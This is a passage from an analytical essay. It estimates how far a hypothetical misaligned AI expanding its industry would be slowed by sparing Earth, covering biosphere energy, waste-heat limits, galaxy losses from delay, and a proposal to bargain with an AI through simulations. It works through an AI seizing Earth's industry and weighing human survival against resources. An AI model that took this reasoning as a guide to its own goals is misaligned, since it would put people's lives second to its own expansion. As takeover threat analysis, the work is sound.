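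Sharing a factory's output avoids this problem, since both sides can use the same supplier. Letting people keep the output of the factories they have today would delay an AI far less than giving them a fixed share of everything it ever builds. By Binder's estimates, an economy that doubled in about a year would take about 20 months to double if people took half of its output. Over thirty doublings, that adds some 20 years, whereas leaving people half of the original factories adds one year.

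### Needed at first, or just handy?

Earth's economy as a whole is the only industrial system known to make all of its own machines, which is the best reason to think that Earth's factories are indispensable. Smaller systems that could do the same exist only as designs. People would also still do most of the physical work until there were enough robots to replace them. In Forethought's account of the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar expect producing millions of humanoid robots to take years, even after engineers have perfected one.

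An AI that wrecked this system too soon would cut off its own seed's supply of chips. An industry that imports 5% of its mass couldn't expand once its stockpile ran out, and it would begin to shrink as its electronics failed.

However, the amounts needed from Earth are tiny. The factory in L5 News takes 4,900 tons from Earth, about a millionth of the world output that Freitas and Gilbreath give. The main scenarios in Metzger and colleagues' paper require at most 41 tonnes. Once a seed has doubled 25 times, one more doubling adds as much productive capacity as Earth had at the start. If the seed can make everything by then, it no longer has much use for Earth's factories as factories.

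Both arguments seem right to me, because they concern different things. A young seed needs access to a very wide range of suppliers, but it doesn't need to own most of them or use most of what they make. Beyond the small amount it needs for closure, more of Earth's industry only saves it time, and each addition saves less. Going from a thousandth of existing industry to a tenth saves 6.6 doublings, while going from a tenth to all of it saves only another 3.3, even though the AI has to take nine times as many factories from people as it already has.

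So a restriction on using Earth's industry can be mild or severe in the seed stage. A ban on all contact with it might set a seed back by decades, or stop it if full closure requires something a small factory can't provide. A rule that let the AI buy a tenth of what factories produce would set it back a few years at most, even at the slow early pace, as long as the AI could choose which tenth.

None of this requires the AI to damage the land, air or water around the factories. It can place orders, hire workers and improve management while people go on living nearby. In Forethought's first stage, it depends on human workers, who produce very little if they are starving. Chip plants also need steady power, clean water and experienced staff, which are easier to get in a functioning society. Until the industry can make all of its own parts, the AI has a selfish reason to keep much of the human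 economy going. That reason weakens as robots replace workers, so it protects people most while the seed is small.

A seed that uses Earth's factories could also grow elsewhere, but a base on Mars, as in Matolcsi's proposal, would still need its vitamins. By Metzger and colleagues' figures, landing a tonne near the Moon's poles takes about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. At that ratio, delivering the tonne of parts a day from the first example would require launching about 1,500 tonnes a year. With 5% imports, those launches would support doubling only until the base had about 10,500 tonnes of plant, or 69,000 tonnes if it had stored its early surplus of parts.

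## Are Earth's living matter and surface worth taking early?

A seed gains little by burning Earth's living matter or by making the surface uninhabitable. All living things hold about as much energy as people use in thirty years, but a small industry can't burn them fast enough to benefit much, and a large one soon outgrows that supply. Waste heat becomes a serious constraint only when industry uses tens of times as much energy as people use today, and by then the industry may be able to move elsewhere.

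### How much energy do living things hold?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. He warns that the figure is from memory and that he hasn't done the calculation for years.

The best count of living matter is *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which combined hundreds of studies. It estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, including 450 billion in plants, 70 billion in bacteria and only 0.06 billion in humans. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) uses a conversion of 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon, which gives a total of 1.9 × 10²² joules.

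A second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Dry living matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, so the total is 1,100 billion tonnes. At 19 megajoules per kilogram, the usual figure for wood, that mass holds 2.1 × 10²² joules.

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and the whole globe, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life’s Quest for Energy* (2025). That is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts across the planet, or 1.5 × 10²² joules a day. The biosphere therefore holds about as much energy as 1.3 days of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or nearly two days of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

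Soares's comparison works better on land, where nearly all the accessible living matter is. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that living things contain 470 billion tonnes of carbon on land and only six billion in the sea, with most of the rest deep underground. An average square metre of land has about 3.2 kilograms of living carbon, which would release 110 million joules if burned. A little over half of sunlight gets through the atmosphere, so the same square metre receives about 16 million joules a day.

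The ratio is about seven, so Soares's figure is somewhat high but the right order of magnitude. It would be correct for land with about 40% more living matter than average. Burning all the living matter in an average square metre of ocean would yield less energy than an hour of sunlight on that area.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), a study of microscopic machines that consume living things, estimates that living matter holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy per square metre of land, about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in an eight-hour day. But the sunlight figure, at most ten million joules, counts only visible light and leaves out the large share of the Sun's energy that arrives as infrared.

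Bar-On and colleagues estimate that their figure for Earth's total biomass is uncertain by a factor of 1.7, mainly because few people have sampled bacteria deep underground. Their figure for plants, which make up most of the living matter an AI could collect, is uncertain by a factor of only 1.2.

### Huge for a seed, tiny soon afterwards

People used about 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours of energy in 2022 (Balbi and Lingam 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*), an average of roughly 20 terawatts. At that rate, the biosphere's energy would last about thirty years.

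A small industry would take far longer to use the biosphere's energy. The 100-tonne lunar seed in NASA's 1980 study would draw about 1.7 megawatts. The table shows how long the whole biosphere could power that seed, and the industry that grows from it, if power use is proportional to size and no energy is wasted.

| Doublings of the seed | Power used | How long the biosphere would last |
|---|---|---|
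| 0 | 1.7 megawatts | 370 million years |
| 10 | 1.7 gigawatts | 360,000 years |
| 20 | 1.8 terawatts | 360 years |
| 24 | 29 terawatts | 22 years |
| 30 | 1,800 terawatts | 4 months |
| 36 | 117,000 terawatts | 2 days |

An industry that captured all of the Sun's output would use the same amount of energy in about fifty millionths of a second.

Earth's living matter stores far more energy than the seed can use at the beginning. The seed could run for a year on the living matter from about 1.5 square kilometres of average land, if power stations burned it and turned a third of the heat into electricity. Five hectares of ordinary solar panels would supply the same electricity every year.

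### What would burning it take?

About 70% of plant matter is stems and tree trunks, scattered over the continents. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that 130 billion tonnes of plant carbon is below ground, mainly in roots. An AI would need machines to cut the trees, dig up the roots, haul it all to a furnace and dry it. Fresh wood is about half water, and boiling off that water takes roughly a seventh of the energy in the wood.

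*Practical and thermodynamic constraints on electromicrobially accelerated CO2 mineralization* equates an energy harvest of 600 × 10¹⁸ joules a year with about 40 billion tonnes of dry plant matter. That is roughly people's total energy use today. To harvest that much every year and still feed everybody, people would need intensive farming, big improvements in crop yields, a population below nine billion, and either vegetarian diets or managed forests. An AI that didn't care whether people ate could ignore these conditions, but even at that pace, clearing the planet would take 27 years.

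To burn the whole biosphere in a year, the AI would need furnaces producing about 630 terawatts of heat, as much as some 210,000 large coal-fired power stations. Industry on that scale would already be many times larger than humanity's, so the AI could burn the biosphere quickly only after the seed stage.

Freitas calculates that burning the whole biosphere would use only about half a percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere, even though he assumed about twice as much living matter as the newer census found. The heat released would hardly warm the oceans if it spread through them evenly. But people would lose all their food, and the carbon in living matter on land alone would add about 220 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air before the oceans absorbed any.

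Living matter might also be useful as a raw material. Freitas considers machines built mostly of carbon, which makes up about 23% of living things by weight but only 0.03% of Earth's crust. By his figures, however, coal deposits contain at least ten trillion tonnes of carbon, about 18 times as much as all living things, and the oceans hold even more as dissolved carbon dioxide.

Converting living matter into such machines would also take more energy than that matter contains. Freitas assumes that each kilogram of machine takes about 100 megajoules to make, while a kilogram of dry wood contains 19. Machines that consumed the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months. If they worked much faster, their heat could burn the living matter before they reached it.

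### Is the gain a rounding error?

Christiano replied to Soares that an AI could use the biosphere's energy to develop slightly faster, but called this gain a "rounding error" compared with the slowdown from keeping Earth livable.

The case for burning the biosphere is stronger than his reply suggests, because an AI could use the energy to build solar panels that would keep producing power. If power stations turned a third of the biosphere's heat into electricity, and solar plants took 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build them, as Binder estimates, that electricity could build enough solar plants to produce about 110 terawatts, five times humanity's present energy use. This would benefit an industry enormously if energy were the only thing it lacked.

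But a seed is short of almost everything else. It would need factories to make all those panels, and the fuel wouldn't supply those factories.

An AI that did need fuel could start with coal, oil and gas. Schramski and colleagues put recoverable fossil fuels at somewhat under 40 × 10²¹ joules, about twice the energy in living things. Fossil fuels lie in concentrated deposits, and the mines, wells and power stations already exist. Adding the biosphere would increase the fuel supply by about half, enough for at most 0.6 of an extra doubling in an industry that runs on fuel alone. At one doubling a year, that would be about seven months of growth, which is certainly significant.

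The gain from burning the biosphere shrinks as soon as the industry has other sources of power. Solar panels covering about 3% of the world's land would generate as much electricity every year as burning the whole biosphere would provide once. On an average patch of land, a panel that converts a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would take about twelve days to generate more than burning the living matter on that patch would provide. Christiano's reply is therefore sound for an AI whose growth depends mainly on factories, but too dismissive for one that can build everything it needs except a power supply.

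Burning Earth's living matter would destroy much more for people than it would provide to the AI. Schramski and colleagues argue that living matter has no substitute, because people depend on it for food and for a habitable planet. In the last two thousand years, people have already reduced the energy stored in it by about 45%, from 35 × 10²¹ joules to 19 × 10²¹. Plants store about 2 × 10²¹ joules a year, so replacing the remaining energy would take about ten years of growth, and regrowing old forests would take much longer.

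### How much heat can Earth take?

Earth's surface may be more valuable to an AI than the life on it. It has room for factories and power plants, close to existing ports, mines and chip plants. The limit on its use is the heat that industry gives off.

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, whether it runs a furnace or a computer. Earth can shed this heat only by radiating it to space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. The waste-heat limit is the most power that industry can use on Earth before the planet becomes too warm for its inhabitants.

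Balbi and Lingam use a simple energy balance to estimate the warming. The Sun delivers 1,360 watts per square metre to a surface facing it. Averaged over the whole sphere, this is 340 watts, of which Earth reflects about 30%. It absorbs the other 238 watts, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. If industry adds q watts per square metre, Earth's radiating temperature T satisfies

σT⁴ = 238 + q,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates. Without the extra heat, T is about 255 kelvin. (The ground is warmer, at about 288 kelvin, because greenhouse gases trap heat.) Since radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, 1% more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.64 kelvin.

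Today's energy use of 20 terawatts is far below that level. The table shows how many times it could double before reaching various shares of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power used (terawatts) | Doublings from today | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016% (today) | 20 | 0 | 0.01 K |
| 1% | 1,200 | 5.9 | 0.64 K |
| 10% | 12,000 | 9.2 | 6 K |
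| 20% | 24,000 | 10.2 | 12 K |
| 84% | 102,000 | 12.3 | 42 K |
| 100% | 121,000 | 12.6 | 48 K |

Balbi and Lingam treat warming of 6, 12 and 42 kelvin as danger thresholds. Nearly six doublings of today's energy use would warm Earth by less than one degree, but only three or four more would be catastrophic.

The real thresholds would come sooner because of feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. With these feedbacks, 1% more heat might eventually warm Earth by around two degrees instead of 0.64. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, sets a limit of about 1,000 terawatts, or 5.6 doublings from today. He cites speculation among climatologists that about twice as much might melt the polar ice caps.

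Freitas doubts that engineering could remove the limit. He argues that giant sunshades would devastate plant life without greatly reducing the heat at the surface. This objection is stronger for large shades than for small ones. By the energy balance above, blocking 1% of sunlight would roughly cancel added heat equal to 1% of sunlight, and plants would lose only about 1% of their light. Blocking 10% would allow industry about three more doublings beyond the 1% level but would harm plants much more. But an AI that could build such shades would already have a large industry in space.

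Briefly exceeding the limit would do less harm than the table suggests, because the oceans warm slowly. If heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight went entirely into the top hundred metres of the oceans, it would warm that layer by about a quarter of a degree in the first year, and 10% would warm it by about 2.5 degrees. Land would heat up faster, especially near the factories, so an AI that wanted to keep people safe could not exceed the limit for long.

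### Land, mines and smoke

Solar power is a partial exception to the heat limit. Sunlight that falls on bare ground turns into heat anyway, and a solar panel only puts some of that energy to use first. Balbi and Lingam point out that panels warm the planet only by darkening its surface.

Even so, panels can darken bright deserts considerably. Suppose the sand reflects 35% of the sunlight, while a panel reflects 10% and turns 20% into electricity. The panel adds heat equal to 25% of the sunlight, which is more than the electricity it generates. It would add very little heat over dark forest or ocean.

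Solar power takes a lot of land instead. At average levels of sunlight, panels of this kind could supply today's 20 terawatts from about 540,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of mainland France. After six doublings, they would cover nearly a quarter of the world's land, and after 8.1 they would cover all of it. Covering the oceans as well would allow fewer than two more doublings.

Schramski and colleagues report that humans have already transformed about 83% of the land that isn't under ice. If the AI covered the remaining 17% with solar panels, its energy use could double about 5.4 times from today's level. It would therefore reach the land limit for solar power slightly before the heat limit for nuclear power, although panels could also share some farmland and float on the sea.

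The 100 trillion robots in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario would use 10,000 terawatts, which would exceed both limits. If nuclear reactors supplied that power, the heat would warm Earth by about 5 kelvin before feedbacks. Solar panels would need almost twice the world's land area to supply it. But only about the last three of the scenario's thirty doublings would come after the robots passed the 1% level.

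Damage from mining and pollution could come much sooner than either limit. An industry that ran entirely on fossil fuels, and doubled every year from today's energy use, would burn 40 × 10²¹ joules in about five and a half years. The carbon dioxide would warm the planet long before the waste heat did. People already use more than 56% of the accessible fresh water, according to Schramski and colleagues, so doubling every use of water would exceed the supply. But most of that water goes to crops, so industry's use could grow by a larger factor than total use could.

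With today's methods, pollution would probably be the first limit, followed by land and then heat. This fits Christiano's view that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are the greater threat to people. But pollution is also the easiest of the three to reduce. An AI couldn't filter out the planet's waste heat, but it could capture its smoke, recycle its water and keep its mines away from people. The extra equipment would slow its growth.

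### How far is a seed from these limits?

An industry starting as small as the NASA seed would have to double about 23.5 times to use as much energy as humanity does now, and about 29.4 times to reach the 1% heat level. Through the first twenty doublings, it would use less than a tenth of the energy people use today. A carelessly run small factory could still poison a river, but a seed can avoid that without giving up a large part of Earth's resources.

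An AI that took over all of humanity's industry would start much closer to the limits. It would be six doublings from the 1% heat level and perhaps already near the limits on water and pollution. Protecting the environment would then restrict the AI almost from the start, although its industry would already be well past the seed stage.

If the AI stopped caring whether anybody could live on Earth, it could keep expanding there beyond the 1% heat level. It would gain about 6.7 doublings before its heat equalled all the sunlight Earth absorbs. The Sun's total output is nearly 32 doublings beyond that point. Freitas concludes that continued growth must eventually happen in space, and Balbi and Lingam also treat moving industry off the planet as a way around the limit.

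An industry that reaches the heat limit should have plenty of energy to move into space. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules. An industry that put 1,200 terawatts into launches for a day could send up about 16 million tonnes, the mass of 160,000 seeds, even if 99% of the energy were wasted. It might still have to stay on Earth if it lacked launchers, or if its factories in space couldn't make all their own parts.

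## How long would sparing Earth delay expansion, and what would be lost?

Sparing Earth would probably delay an expanding AI by between a few weeks and about ten years. Even with a ten-year delay, the AI would lose only about one part in 500 million of what it could otherwise have reached. The length of the delay depends mostly on how much slower industry grows off Earth than on it, which nobody knows.

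### Guesses of a month

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year", though he said this depends a lot on how quickly AI and industry take off. He would expect a slowdown of hours or days if growth were as fast as it is on the views associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, but he finds those views implausible.

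Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research give similar figures. He thinks keeping people physically alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. This estimate allows for people living in shelters while industry wrecks the environment. In the comments, he estimates that leaving Earth intact and growing in space instead would take less than three years longer, and probably less than one.

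Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives these numbers. Greenblatt says the AI might expand at full speed until it can build shelters, pause as needed while it moves people in, and then finish expanding. One commenter suspected that starting from the Moon and then Mercury would be far slower than starting from Earth, because some delays there are hard to get around, but hadn't calculated the difference either.

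### Counting the doublings that have to move

A rough calculation is possible. An AI that spares Earth has to stop growing there at the waste-heat limit, at about 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. One that didn't care could carry on to 100%, which is log₂ 100, or about 6.6, more doublings. To spare Earth, the AI has to do those 6.6 doublings somewhere else. If a doubling takes a time T_E on Earth and T_S in space, then

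delay = 6.6 × (T_S − T_E) + time lost in moving.

If each doubling takes a week longer in space, the AI loses about seven weeks, plus the time needed to move there. If each takes a year longer, it loses 6.6 years.

The formula also shows what the published guesses assume. If we ignore the time the move takes, a one-month delay means each doubling in space takes only four and a half days longer than on Earth. Greenblatt's three years would allow five and a half extra months per doubling.

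Whether a delay of only a few days is realistic depends on how fast industry is growing when it reaches the heat limit. Suppose doublings take twice as long in space. If industry on Earth is doubling once a year, the delay is 6.6 years. If it is doubling every 16 days, as in Binder's solar design, the delay is about three and a half months. The heat limit comes late in the expansion, so growth may well have sped up by then, but even a one-month delay would require it to have sped up a lot.

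Growth might not be slower in space. A solar panel in orbit that always faces the Sun gets about seven times as much light as an average patch of ground. If that advantage outweighs the difficulty of finding materials and working far from other factories, sparing Earth causes no delay, because even an indifferent AI would leave anyway. The evidence for slower growth is thin. The long lunar nights that halve the NASA factory's speed wouldn't affect collectors in orbit around the Sun.

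### What the move adds

The formula is too pessimistic in one way. After Earth's factories reach the heat limit, they can keep making machines and send them all into space. If doublings take twice as long in space as on Earth and every new machine arrives, the delay falls from 6.6 of Earth's doubling times to about 4.7.

But launching machines could use more energy than making them. If building them takes as much energy as Freitas estimates, and launchers waste nine-tenths of the energy they use, launching takes about six times as much energy as building. If only a tenth of what Earth could have built ends up in space, the industry there needs about 3.3 more doublings (log₂ 10) to make up for it. In the slow case, with one-year doublings on Earth and two-year doublings in space, the total delay is then about 11 years. If doublings take 16 days in both places, it is less than two months.

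Flight times matter only if the AI waits until the last minute to move. Apollo took about three days to reach the Moon, and a trip to Mars usually takes more than six months. An AI that foresaw the heat limit could send the first machines before reaching it.

Keeping Earth clean before the industry reaches the heat limit also slows growth. Suppose the AI starts with all of humanity's industry and spends a tenth of its output on controlling pollution. Each of the 5.9 doublings between today's energy use and the heat limit then takes about 11% longer. That adds eight months in total if the industry would otherwise double every year, or ten days if it would otherwise double every 16 days.

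### How long would shelters take?

Greenblatt's lower figure, for shelters, is easier to support. If eight billion people each need ten tonnes of shelter, the total is 80 billion tonnes. An industry that draws as much power per tonne as NASA's seed would weigh about 70 billion tonnes when it reaches the 1% heat level, so building the shelters at that point would take more than it could make in one doubling.

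Three doublings later, the industry weighs about 570 billion tonnes, and the shelters weigh a seventh of that. By the withheld-resource formula, building them at that point delays the industry by 0.22 of a doubling. That is 80 days if industry doubles every year, or three and a half days if it doubles every 16 days. So Greenblatt's figure of less than a month holds if industry doubles at least once every four and a half months and the AI can move people quickly.

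The oceans take years to warm fully, so the AI would have some time to finish the shelters after passing the heat limit. People would survive this plan, but forests, farms and most wild animals probably wouldn't.

Keeping people only as digital copies could delay expansion even less. Greenblatt thinks the AI might lose about a trillionth of its resources this way. If each year of delay loses a five-billionth of those resources, a trillionth is equivalent to less than two days' delay.

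### When waiting is free

A delay in industry puts distant galaxies out of reach only if it also delays the probes. If a careful AI has to check its successors' goals before launching probes, as Matolcsi expects in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, sparing Earth might not delay the launch at all.

The probes leave once the AI has finished these checks and its industry is ready. Suppose the industry would be ready in year 12, and sparing Earth pushes that back by 6.6 years. If the checks take 20 years, the probes leave in year 20 either way, so sparing Earth doesn't delay them. If the checks take 15 years, sparing Earth delays the probes by 3.6 years. If they take 10, it delays them by the full 6.6.

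This works best if the AI can do its thinking on computers it already has. If it needs computers that the new industry has yet to build, slower growth also slows the checks, and some or all of the delay comes back.

An AI in more of a hurry might launch its first probes before its industry reached the heat limit on Earth. Obeying the limit afterwards wouldn't delay those probes.

Waiting can increase the number of galaxies the AI reaches if it leads to faster probes. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so probes that fly a millionth faster reach about three millionths more galaxies. That gain would offset the loss from a delay of about 15,000 years.

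### From years to galaxies

The estimate of the yearly loss comes from Ord (2021), *The Edges of Our Universe*. Ord estimates that the region reachable at the speed of light has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year.

A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius r, so shrinking the radius by a small amount dr reduces the volume by a fraction of about 3 × dr/r. For a radius of 16.5 billion light years, the loss is about one part in 5.5 billion a year, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. This amounts to about three galaxies a year.

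| Delay | Basis for the figure | Share lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Christiano's guess for keeping Earth livable | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| Seven weeks | One extra week per doubling | 1 in 40 billion | 0.4 |
| One year | Greenblatt's likely maximum | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| Three years | Greenblatt's outer figure for growing in space | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 |
| 6.6 years | One extra year per doubling | 1 in 760 million | 20 |

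A five-year delay would lose an AI a billionth. Greenblatt's claim that sparing Earth would lose it less than that therefore holds if each doubling takes less than about nine months longer in space than on Earth, not counting any delay from the move itself.

The galaxy counts are averages. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, and a whole group moves out of reach at about the same time. A one-month delay would therefore usually lose the AI no galaxies, with a small chance of losing many.

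Some people in these debates use a lower rate of about one galaxy every few years, which slower probes would explain. A probe at half the speed of light can get only half as far, so an eighth as many galaxies are within reach and the yearly loss is an eighth as large, or one galaxy every 2.7 years. At a tenth of the speed of light, the loss is about one galaxy every three centuries. The share of reachable galaxies lost each year stays at about one in five billion, because the total shrinks by the same factor. According to Ord, this holds down to about 2% of the speed of light, below which the particular arrangement of nearby galaxies starts to matter.

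Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that these figures need not push humanity into a rush, because the relative loss is what matters, and it is slow. By his later calculations, waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable universe, and losing 1% takes 50 million years.

The galaxies that a short delay puts out of reach are the last ones an AI would reach. Ord calculates that travellers at a steady speed could reach half of the galaxies available to them within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. Extending his figures gives a travel time of roughly 400 billion years for a probe launched today at nearly the speed of light to reach the galaxies that a one-year delay loses. An AI with any noticeable impatience would give those galaxies almost no weight, and would mind the delay because it postponed everything else.

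For a patient AI whose future ends on a fixed date, losing a year's output can also matter more than the missing galaxies. If that future lasts a billion years, the lost output matters five times as much. The two losses are equal at five billion years, and at a trillion years the missing galaxies matter 200 times as much.

All of this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that there is some evidence against that model. If the expansion doesn't keep accelerating, a delay might not put any galaxies out of reach.

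### What if aliens are expanding too?

An AI would lose more by delaying if other civilisations were also expanding. Matolcsi argues in his proposal that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have taken over Earth. He concludes that an AI that delays for a year loses at most one part in a hundred million of what it could reach, which is 50 times Ord's figure.

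The true maximum may be slightly higher than this figure. Suppose aliens 100 million light years away in every direction start expanding at the same time as the AI, and both sides travel at nearly the speed of light. They meet halfway, so the AI gets a sphere with a radius of 50 million light years. If the AI starts a year late, the meeting point moves half a light year towards Earth. By the same formula for volume, the AI loses 3 × 0.5 / 50 million, or three parts in a hundred million. If the aliens started earlier, the AI's sphere would be smaller, and a year's delay would lose it a larger share.

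By Matolcsi's figure, an AI loses a billionth by delaying about five weeks, so Greenblatt's claim fails for any longer delay. These galaxies are also so much closer that the AI would reach them in about 50 million years instead of 400 billion. A very slightly impatient AI might therefore still care about them.

### The hole in the Dyson sphere

By Yudkowsky's figure, an AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Ord puts the loss from a year's delay at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything an AI could reach, which includes between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The two figures are similar only by coincidence, because they are shares of different totals. As a share of all those stars' light, the light that Earth needs is only around 10⁻³².

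The two losses also happen at different times. An AI loses sunlight through a hole in its shell only after it has built the shell, when its industry is already enormous. Over a year of collecting energy for probes, the hole delays it by about 0.014 seconds. The delay from sparing Earth starts much earlier, while the industry is still growing on the planet.

The comparison is closer for an AI that never leaves the solar system. Leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would lose it 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output over a billion years. Collecting nothing for one year would lose it one billionth of that output, so the hole loses it as much as a pause of just over five months.

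An AI that goes further would lose very little even by giving people the whole Sun. Greenblatt puts the loss from giving them a star at far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. Ord estimates that each second of delay puts thousands of stars out of reach, so giving up one star is like a delay of less than a thousandth of a second. An AI that was willing to spare people but worried about resources should focus on shortening the delay, and could be generous with nearly everything else.

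### Is a galaxy still a lot when there are 20 billion?

The people in this debate mostly agree that the loss is a tiny fraction of the total, but they disagree about whether an AI would care about the fraction or the absolute amount.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that even if sparing Earth loses only a billionth of the galaxies within reach, that could still be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI with a slight liking for people might always choose one more galaxy put to its favourite use over one inhabited planet.

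Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, whereas by slight caring he means that an AI will set aside a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even after learning that it is extremely rich. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

The disagreement depends on whether the value an AI gives to people rises with its wealth. Suppose one AI values people's survival as much as five galaxies. It would lose three by delaying a year, so it spares Earth. If it then learns that the reachable universe holds ten times as many galaxies, it would lose 30 by the same delay, and it no longer spares Earth. A second AI will give up a billionth of whatever it has. It spares Earth in both cases, because the amount it will give up also grows tenfold.

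Another commenter thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to care proportionally, arguing that people do so because they are bad at grasping large numbers and that an AI with the same weakness would be worse at many other things. Greenblatt answered that preferences don't have to be about how much matter is arranged in a particular way. An AI might respect the wishes of beings who already exist, as many people would respect the wishes of aliens who wanted to keep their planet. It could also follow a rule against killing people without misjudging how big a galaxy is.

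The size of the loss depends on how an AI measures it. One commenter estimated that the matter needed to support one person comfortably, about eight tonnes, could perform roughly 10³⁹ computing operations a second at the physical limit. All of today's computers together would take about three billion years to do what that matter could do in one second. He concluded that an AI would never keep people in their bodies. But eight tonnes for each person alive comes to only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. Setting it aside would be a huge waste to an AI that counts operations, but negligible to one that measures the loss as a share of all available matter.

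Even if an AI divided its resources in proportion to how much it cared about each thing, it might have to divide them among a great many things. Yudkowsky remarks that a billionaire who gave $77 to one thing after another would run out of money before he reached three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. One of Greenblatt's readers similarly suggested that an AI might care slightly about so many things that people wouldn't get a billionth of its resources.

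Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI intrinsically cares enough to give up more than one part in ten billion of its resources to keep people alive at about 35%. By Ord's figures, an AI would lose that share by delaying six months. Greenblatt's estimate of the delay for shelters and Christiano's for keeping Earth livable both fall within that limit. But if each doubling took a year longer in space, the AI would lose 6.6 years, and it would have to care about 13 times as much to accept that delay.

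### Why ten planets aren't enough

Matolcsi's opening offer was ten planets for a simulated AI that spares people. If a galaxy has a hundred billion stars with one planet each, the AI would lose about 300 billion planets by delaying a year. Ten planets would make up for a delay of about a thousandth of a second.

An AI that simply wanted planets would accept the offer only if it thought the odds that it was in a simulation were at least 30 billion to one. Matolcsi therefore proposes that the simulators find out how much an AI expects to lose from the delay and promise it significantly more. He thinks enough people alive today care about their families' survival to get one part in ten million of humanity's future resources set aside for these rewards.

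Whether that is enough depends on how likely humanity is to survive and make the payments. Let q be the chance that humanity succeeds in building an AI that shares its aims, N the number of simulations it then runs, R the reward in each, and L what a real AI loses by sparing Earth. The odds that an AI is in a simulation are then qN to (1 − q), and sparing people is worth it if

N × R > L × (1 − q)/q.

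Simulators who run N simulations with a reward of R in each give up N × R in total. The number of simulations doesn't change the total they need to give up, at least if the AI weighs gains by their probability, because a million small rewards then work as well as one reward a million times as large. Matolcsi accepts this in reply to a commenter, but would still run many simulations in case the AI instead considers only whether it is probably in a simulation.

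The table gives the smallest total payment that would be enough, in galaxies.

| Humanity's chance of success | One month's delay | One year's delay | 6.6 years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 3 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 27 | 180 |
| 1% | 25 | 300 | 2,000 |

One part in ten million of 20 billion galaxies is 2,000 galaxies, so Matolcsi's budget covers even a 6.6-year delay, as long as humanity has about a 1% chance of success. The budget would fall short if aliens were expanding nearby. At his own figure of one part in a hundred million a year, a 6.6-year delay with a 10% chance of success would take about six parts in ten million.

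One critic of the proposal compared the trade to two people negotiating over a pie. If one would almost certainly win a fight, the other can bargain only for a share about as small as his chance of winning. For humanity, such a share might mean surviving for a year instead of a billion years. The formula has the same form, but a year's delay is worth only a five-billionth of the pie, so humanity could bargain for it unless its chance of winning was below about one in five billion.

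Some AIs would accept much less. An AI that only wanted to survive, or to finish some limited task, wouldn't care about losing a few galaxies at the edge of the universe. It might value a safe place to run more than any number of planets.

The future people who would have to give up the galaxies could be harder to persuade than the AI. Matolcsi compared his promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult income on action figures, which Matolcsi thinks a grown man would usually keep. A commenter objected that small sums seem trivial to people today because each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Future people who valued every galaxy equally would think 2,000 galaxies a great deal to give up for one planet.
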